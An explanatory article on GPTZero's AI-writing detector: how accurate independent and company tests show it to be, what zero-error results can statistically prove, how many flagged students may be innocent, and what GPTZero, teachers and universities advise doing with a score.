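GPTZero's best result in an independent test so far comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tested version 2026-05-11-base. The test used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 authors and split equally among blog posts, fiction and scientific writing. GPTZero labelled none of them as AI or mixed. It also missed only two of 297 AI passages written from a basic prompt, so the lack of false positives wasn't a result of labelling everything human. When the AI model imitated a particular author's style, GPTZero missed 32 of 297 passages, or 11%.

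Epoch writes that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, which contradicts the company's account. The company's account is more credible because it comes with a technical paper on the trained classifier, but the company may well have caused Epoch's mistake. In September 2025, almost two years after the change, GPTZero's help page still said the detector used both measurements. The correction appears in a version of the page dated 24 July 2026, while Epoch tested the detector versions available in June. The disagreement doesn't affect Epoch's error count, which depends only on the verdicts GPTZero returned.

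### What zero errors can prove

GPTZero's *Keep what's human in the classroom* reports a false-positive rate below 0.03% for version 5.0, or about 1 in 4,000 human texts. It also reports no errors on 10,402 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The essays tested included 914 by English language learners and 1,172 by students with disabilities. GPTZero ran the test in November 2026 and says the detector had not trained on these particular essays.

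Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out values of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest value that remains is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For Epoch's 495 passages, the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 0.6%. If GPTZero wrongly flagged six in every thousand human texts, it would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on Epoch's test. For the 10,402 essays, the limit is about 0.029%, which agrees with the company's claim of less than 0.03%. For the 914 essays by English learners alone, it is about 0.33%.

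This calculation assumes that the texts are independent. But Epoch took five passages from each author, and an author whose style triggers one false positive might trigger several. If errors depended entirely on the author, the test would amount to 99 observations and the limit would rise to about 3%. The correct limit is probably between the two figures.

The formula also applies only to writing like that in the sample. Epoch chose established authors with a substantial body of published work, who have probably developed more distinctive styles than a first-year student imitating a model essay. The false positive rate for students could therefore be above 0.6%.

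The PERSUADE essays are much closer to classroom writing, but the company was testing its own product. Adam and colleagues themselves warn that results on texts similar to the training data are "overly optimistic" and can hide large differences in how detectors handle unfamiliar writing. They also acknowledge that companies can cherry-pick their test sets. Making no errors on ten thousand school essays is still a strong result for essays of that kind, but it is weaker evidence of how GPTZero would handle a graduate exam or a lab report.

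The company's figures for non-native writers have also improved. GPTZero's *Don't Train Your Models on Bad Data* still gives an older false positive rate of 1.1% on TOEFL essays, which would be one error if it refers to the 91 essays from Liang's study. By the company's count, version 5.0 made no errors on those 91 essays, or on 13,461 longer texts by non-native writers from five other collections.

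The 91 essays are no longer a very demanding test. They have been public since 2023, the company had every reason to work on them, and a perfect score on so few texts is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The larger collections are better evidence that GPTZero has mostly fixed the problem that Liang and colleagues found, but I still want an outside group to repeat the test on essays the company has never seen. Pratama tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on research abstracts, using newer AI models, and still reported bias affecting non-native speakers, though that finding is for the three tools together rather than GPTZero alone.

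### How many flagged students would be innocent

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of flagged students who are innocent can be higher or lower than 1%, because it also depends on the base rate (the share of submitted essays written by AI) and on how many of those essays the detector catches.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 written by AI and 900 by students, and the detector catches 90 of the AI essays. The table shows the results at four false-positive rates, from the figure Futurism gave in 2023 to GPTZero's current claim.

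| False-positive rate | Innocent essays flagged | All essays flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 270 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 108 | 17% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.03% | 0.27 | 90.27 | 0.3% |

At a false positive rate of 20%, a flagged student is more likely to be innocent than guilty. At 1%, about one flag in eleven is wrong, which is a lot if a flag alone can lead to a zero. At 0.03%, the school would expect roughly one false flag for every four batches of this size.

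When fewer students cheat, a larger share of flags are wrong, even if the detector's error rate stays the same. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays and the detector caught nine, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten false flags, so slightly more than half of the flagged essays would be human-written. A low catch rate also raises the share of wrong flags. In the 2023 results on academic abstracts, the false-positive rate was about 2% and the detector caught 24% of AI texts. At those rates, about 40% of the flags in the original example would be wrong.

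Davalos and Yin also ran 305 Texas A&M application essays from summer 2023, after ChatGPT's release, through the same two detectors. The detectors flagged 27 of them, or about 9%. If they still wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of human writing, roughly three to six of those 27 applicants had written their own essays.

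## What GPTZero tells teachers to do with a score

GPTZero tells teachers not to punish students over its results, even when a flag is correct. It has given some kind of warning since 2023. But it also publishes a looser version of this rule, and teachers and universities differ on how much a score should count.

### Two rules about punishment

GPTZero says on a support page last updated on 20 October 2026 that its results "should not be used to punish students". It recommends treating them as "one of many pieces in a holistic assessment of student work", because AI writing keeps changing and the detector will always mistake some human writing for AI and some AI writing for human.

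Many schools use a weaker rule, that a score must not be the only evidence. GPTZero's site has this rule too. In *Falsely Accused of AI Cheating?*, a guide for accused students, Barlow writes that the company doesn't recommend using a detector result as "the only evidence for academic punishment".

Suppose a teacher has a vague essay with a score of 90%. Under the weaker rule, the vagueness and the score together could justify a zero, even though vagueness proves very little and the score is most of the evidence. Under the stronger rule, the score can only prompt the teacher to look for other evidence, and that evidence must justify the penalty on its own. Quarterman's professor, who had a poor answer and a detector result, arguably met the weaker rule but not the stronger one.

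The October wording blurs this distinction slightly, because a score used in an assessment that ends in a penalty has contributed to that penalty. In an earlier FAQ, still online in December 2025, GPTZero used the same sentence about punishment but recommended its Writing Reports, which show how a student wrote a document, as part of the holistic assessment.

It is harder to say when the stronger rule began. In an early interview with Toronto Life, *These technologies are brilliant, but we need safeguards against them*, Tian said teachers wanted the tool to help start conversations, and that it had moved on from the beta's black-and-white verdicts. On 17 May 2023, UC San Diego's *GenAI, Cheating and Reporting to the AI Office* quoted OpenAI's warning that its classifier should not be "the sole piece of evidence", and added that GPTZero had issued a similar disclaimer, which sounds more like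 the weaker rule. The exact sentence about not punishing students appears in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Guidance for Maricopa Faculty Regarding Generative AI Tools and Academic Misconduct*. That guidance is undated but cites a chatbot's answer from November 2023, so it can't be older than that.

### What the number means and where it is least reliable

GPTZero's percentage is a probability. Barlow explains in *Why Does My Writing Get Flagged as AI (When It's Not)?* that a score of 80% does not mean AI wrote 80% of the sentences. Turnitin's percentage does estimate how much of the text AI wrote. It would be understandable for teachers to confuse the two, since GPTZero says on a product page that it will suggest "what percentage of your text is likely to be AI-generated".

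Tian says a score under 50% means the text is more likely human, and a score over 50% deserves a closer look. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a Maryland teacher who lowered 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz's grade after a detector gave her assignment a 30.76% probability of AI use. NPR doesn't name the detector, but by Tian's guidance that score would mean the text was more likely human. After meeting Ostovitz's mother, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

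The support page also lists several weaknesses. The detector is more accurate on longer texts, and on whole documents than on paragraphs or sentences, so a single highlighted sentence is the weakest evidence it offers. It also does better on text that resembles its training data, which is mostly English prose by adults. This limitation matters for a product sold to schools, although the company's results on school essays suggest it handles at least one kind of teenage writing well.

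GPTZero also warns that the classifier can flag "highly procedural text" and advises using it on the more descriptive parts of a document. In a lab report, that would probably rule out the methods section, where every student describes the same steps in similar words. The classifier is also less reliable on heavily edited AI text. It now has a label for paraphrased AI writing, but the company calls that result a signal to look at the writing process.

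### The three steps after a flag

GPTZero's *I'm an educator who has found AI-generated text by my students*, also updated on 20 October 2026, recommends three steps. The title rather assumes the answer, but the advice itself is more careful:

1. Have the student demonstrate their understanding in a controlled environment, such as an in-person assessment or an editor that tracks changes.
2. Ask for drafts, revision histories or brainstorming notes. If the student typed the text with several edits over a reasonable period, the company considers it likely to be authentic.
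3. Look for a long-term pattern of AI-generated text, rather than a single instance.

The first step tests whether the student understands the essay, which doesn't quite show who wrote it. A student can understand an essay that a chatbot wrote, or be too nervous to explain their own work well. Questions about the particular essay help more than a general test. UC San Diego suggested asking about the student's writing process, choices in the text and references. The second step tests authorship more directly. An edit history did a lot to clear Quarterman, but this step only works if the student has kept one.

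### Why repeated flags can mislead

The third step seems sensible because several flags suggest a habit, while one could be chance. Suppose GPTZero wrongly flags 1% of human essays, and its errors are random. The chance that it flags two essays by the same honest student is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Two flags would then be strong evidence of AI use.

But if a student's style causes the errors, the second flag tells the teacher little that the first did not. Let p be a student's personal false-positive rate, which varies from one student to another. The chance that a randomly chosen honest student gets two false flags on two essays is

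$$E[p^2] = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where p̄ is the average rate and Var(p) is the variance between students. The one-in-10,000 figure leaves out the variance. In the extreme case, GPTZero flags 1% of honest students every time and the rest never. The average rate is still 1%, but one student in 100 gets two false flags.

The effect is large even in a milder case. Suppose 2% of students have a false positive rate of 30% and everyone else has a rate of 0.4%, still averaging about 1%. About one honest student in 550 would get flagged on both of two essays. If 1,000 honest students each handed in five essays, about ten would be flagged at least twice, compared with about one if the errors were random.

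GPTZero attributes false positives to writing style. Barlow lists predictable vocabulary and formulaic structure among the causes, and says multilingual writers are especially likely to be affected. Edwin Thomas, an engineer at GPTZero, tells her that the detector can also make mistakes on "an uncommon style" it hasn't encountered before. These explanations are nearly opposite, but a student may write in either style on every assignment.

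Earlier flags can then count against the student. Davalos and Yin describe a student, Olmsted, whose teacher told her that a detector had flagged her writing at least once before. She disputed the accusation and stressed that she has autism spectrum disorder. Her case isn't part of GPTZero's record, but a teacher following GPTZero's third step would reason the same way. Comparing several detectors, as UC San Diego suggested in 2023, has a similar weakness, because predictable prose can mislead all of them.

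A long run of flags is unlikely to be pure chance. More likely, the student regularly uses AI or regularly writes in a way the detector misreads. A teacher could try to tell which by scanning something the student wrote under supervision. If GPTZero flags that too, the student's style is the likely cause. If it flags only the homework, AI use becomes more plausible, though the results may also differ because timed writing is often shorter and less polished. Texas Tech University's *AI Detectors* suggests collecting an in-class sample for comparison, but GPTZero's third step doesn't include this check.

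How much this matters depends on the average error rate. GPTZero claims that version 5.0 produces fewer than one false positive in 50,000 essay-length texts. If that holds for coursework, then even in the worst case, it would flag at most one honest student in 50,000 every time. At the 1% to 2% rate that Davalos and Yin measured on application essays, the worst case would be 100 to 200 students flagged every time at a university of 10,000.

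### Recording how a student writes

GPTZero also offers students a way to collect the evidence needed for its second step. An early tool, Origin, recorded the writing process as a video. The Daily Princetonian described it as a response to worries about false accusations. On 18 September 2024, the company launched a fuller set of authorship tools, about a month after Grammarly (2024) announced a similar product. According to GPTZero (2024), the new report covered time spent editing, the number of editors, copying and pasting, and a video replay. It was free for teachers and students that school year.

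The current version builds its replay from a Google Doc's revision history, or records the typing in GPTZero's own editor. It marks large pastes on a timeline and shows what the writer pasted. It also scores how natural the typing looks, based on pauses, bursts and corrections.

GPTZero calls the report "evidence of process, not a verdict", but advertises it with the slogan "Typing patterns don't lie". Typing patterns can mislead, because a student who drafts in another app and pastes the result will produce a suspicious spike. *Proving Humanity* (Gaviola, 2026) points out that a cheat can also type out a chatbot's answer while reading it in another tab. The company gives error rates for its text detector on the same page, but none for the typing score.

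A more basic objection is that students end up having to prove their innocence. Gaviola makes this point about Quarterman, who might have failed the class if he had been less savvy. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre warns that detector cases can put the burden of proof on students who don't know the misconduct process. It adds that assignments requiring students to show how they worked can burden them with documentation that distracts from the work itself.

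In *The #1 AI Detector for Students*, GPTZero says it is "not about 'catching students'" and promises to promote collaboration over punishment. It also advertises its replay tool with "Never be falsely accused of cheating by any plagiarism checker". No recording can guarantee that, and the student still has to supply the proof. A better reason to use the tool is that a student may need a record of their work even if nobody uses a detector. In all three of the main court and university cases, teachers suspected students before running GPTZero.

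### Accuracy claims, sales and a new owner

GPTZero advises teachers not to punish students over a score, yet it markets its detector as 99.9% accurate. It has offered $1,000 to the first person who finds a human text of at least 750 words, from 2020 or earlier, that version 5.0 rates as 75% AI or more. It also pays $100 for each accepted example of at least 300 published words. These offers are a good way to find errors, but they won't produce an error rate. Unpublished student essays don't qualify for the $100 prize.

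Brown University gives a better reason than GPTZero does for not penalizing a student based on a score. It says a detector cannot determine how a student used AI. One student may have asked a program to tidy a paragraph, which some courses allow, while another had it write the whole essay. Even a detector that never misidentified AI text could not show which of these had happened.

Teachers on GPTZero's educator plan can scan 250 files in a batch, according to the company's *What products do you have for educators?* Inside Higher Ed also reported on a partnership with K16 Solutions to scan submissions across a college's whole learning management system. Scanning more essays means holding more of the follow-up conversations that GPTZero's guidance requires.

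On 23 June 2026 Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed to buy GPTZero for an undisclosed sum. *Superhuman buys GPTZero* (Dina, 2026) reports that GPTZero had $30 million in annual recurring revenue and 30 staff, who would join Superhuman. Less than two years earlier, when GPTZero launched its authorship tools, it had contrasted itself with detectors from "companies that profit off AI usage, like OpenAI and Grammarly". Tian argued then that such businesses had less incentive to invest in proper detection.

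By that argument, the sale gives users a reason to worry. Gaviola notes that Superhuman lets people "humanize" up to 1,500 AI-generated words for free, while Barlow warns students on GPTZero's site that disguising AI text can be "intentional deception". Superhuman says combining its knowledge of how people write with GPTZero's detection will give a fuller picture of where a text came from. GPTZero says its mission stays the same. The sale does create a conflict of interest, but that isn't evidence that the detector has got worse.

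In October 2026, Tian and his co-founder Alex Cui spoke to Fortune for *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Tian called detection an "initial response" and a sort of "band-aid" for larger questions about writing. He credited the journalist John McPhee, who taught him at Princeton, with stressing drafting and editing. That emphasis fits the company's interest in recording how people write, but schools still buy the detector, and their teachers decide how much to use it to police students.

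### How teachers use it

John Grady, who teaches language and literature at Shaker Heights High School in Ohio, puts every student essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, he checks the revision history to see how long the student spent and how many edits they made. If both look low, he asks the student about it. Grady told NPR that students who used AI admit it about 75% of the time. He then has them rewrite the work for less credit.

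This is close to what GPTZero recommends, and Tian endorsed it, calling the detector "a tool in the toolkit and not the final smoking gun". In the cases Grady describes, the penalty follows an admission rather than a score. His 75% figure is a rough recollection, though, and doesn't show how many of the students who deny using AI are honest.

GPTZero flagged an English assignment by Zi Shi, who attends the same school but isn't one of Grady's students. His teacher suggested that Grammarly might have triggered the flag. Shi, whose first language is Mandarin, said he wrote the assignment himself and used Grammarly only to clean it up. He compared detectors to a smoke alarm, which can give a useful warning or a false one.

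Carrie Cofer, an English teacher in Cleveland, uploaded a chapter of her own doctoral dissertation to GPTZero and remembers a score of 89% or 91% AI. She would advise her district against paying for detectors. In a national poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used an AI detector during the previous school year.

### What universities advise

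Some universities advise against using detectors. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre does not recommend them for assessment, and the university has no licence for one. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* cites unreliable results, bias against non-native speakers, distrust in the classroom and the growing market for tools that disguise AI text. The University of Minnesota, which expelled Yang, says in *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* that it does not centrally support or recommend any detector, and that talking with the student is the most effective way to find out how they used AI.

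Other schools let teachers treat a score as a reason to talk with the student. Brown tells teachers to use scores as "conversation starters" and to ask students how they approached the assignment. UC San Diego called detector output the beginning of an investigation, and told teachers who use detectors to warn students in writing beforehand. Maricopa and Texas Tech go further and allow a score as evidence, as long as it isn't the only evidence.

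Mollenkamp reported in 2023 that some people dislike the term "false positive" because a flag is only meant to start a conversation. That objection makes sense only if the conversation does little harm to an honest student. In a report covered by Education Week (2024), 40% of teachers said a student had got into trouble for how they reacted to being questioned about AI misuse.

The University of Kentucky also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much even when you know its limits. A teacher who has just seen a score of 95% may not listen to the student with an open mind. But teachers without a detector have biases too. Gegg-Harrison expected them to suspect mainly non-native speakers and speakers of marginalised dialects, because they don't expect clean prose from these students. Scanning every essay, as Grady does, stops a teacher from choosing whom to check,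 but it also exposes a larger number of honest students to a false flag.
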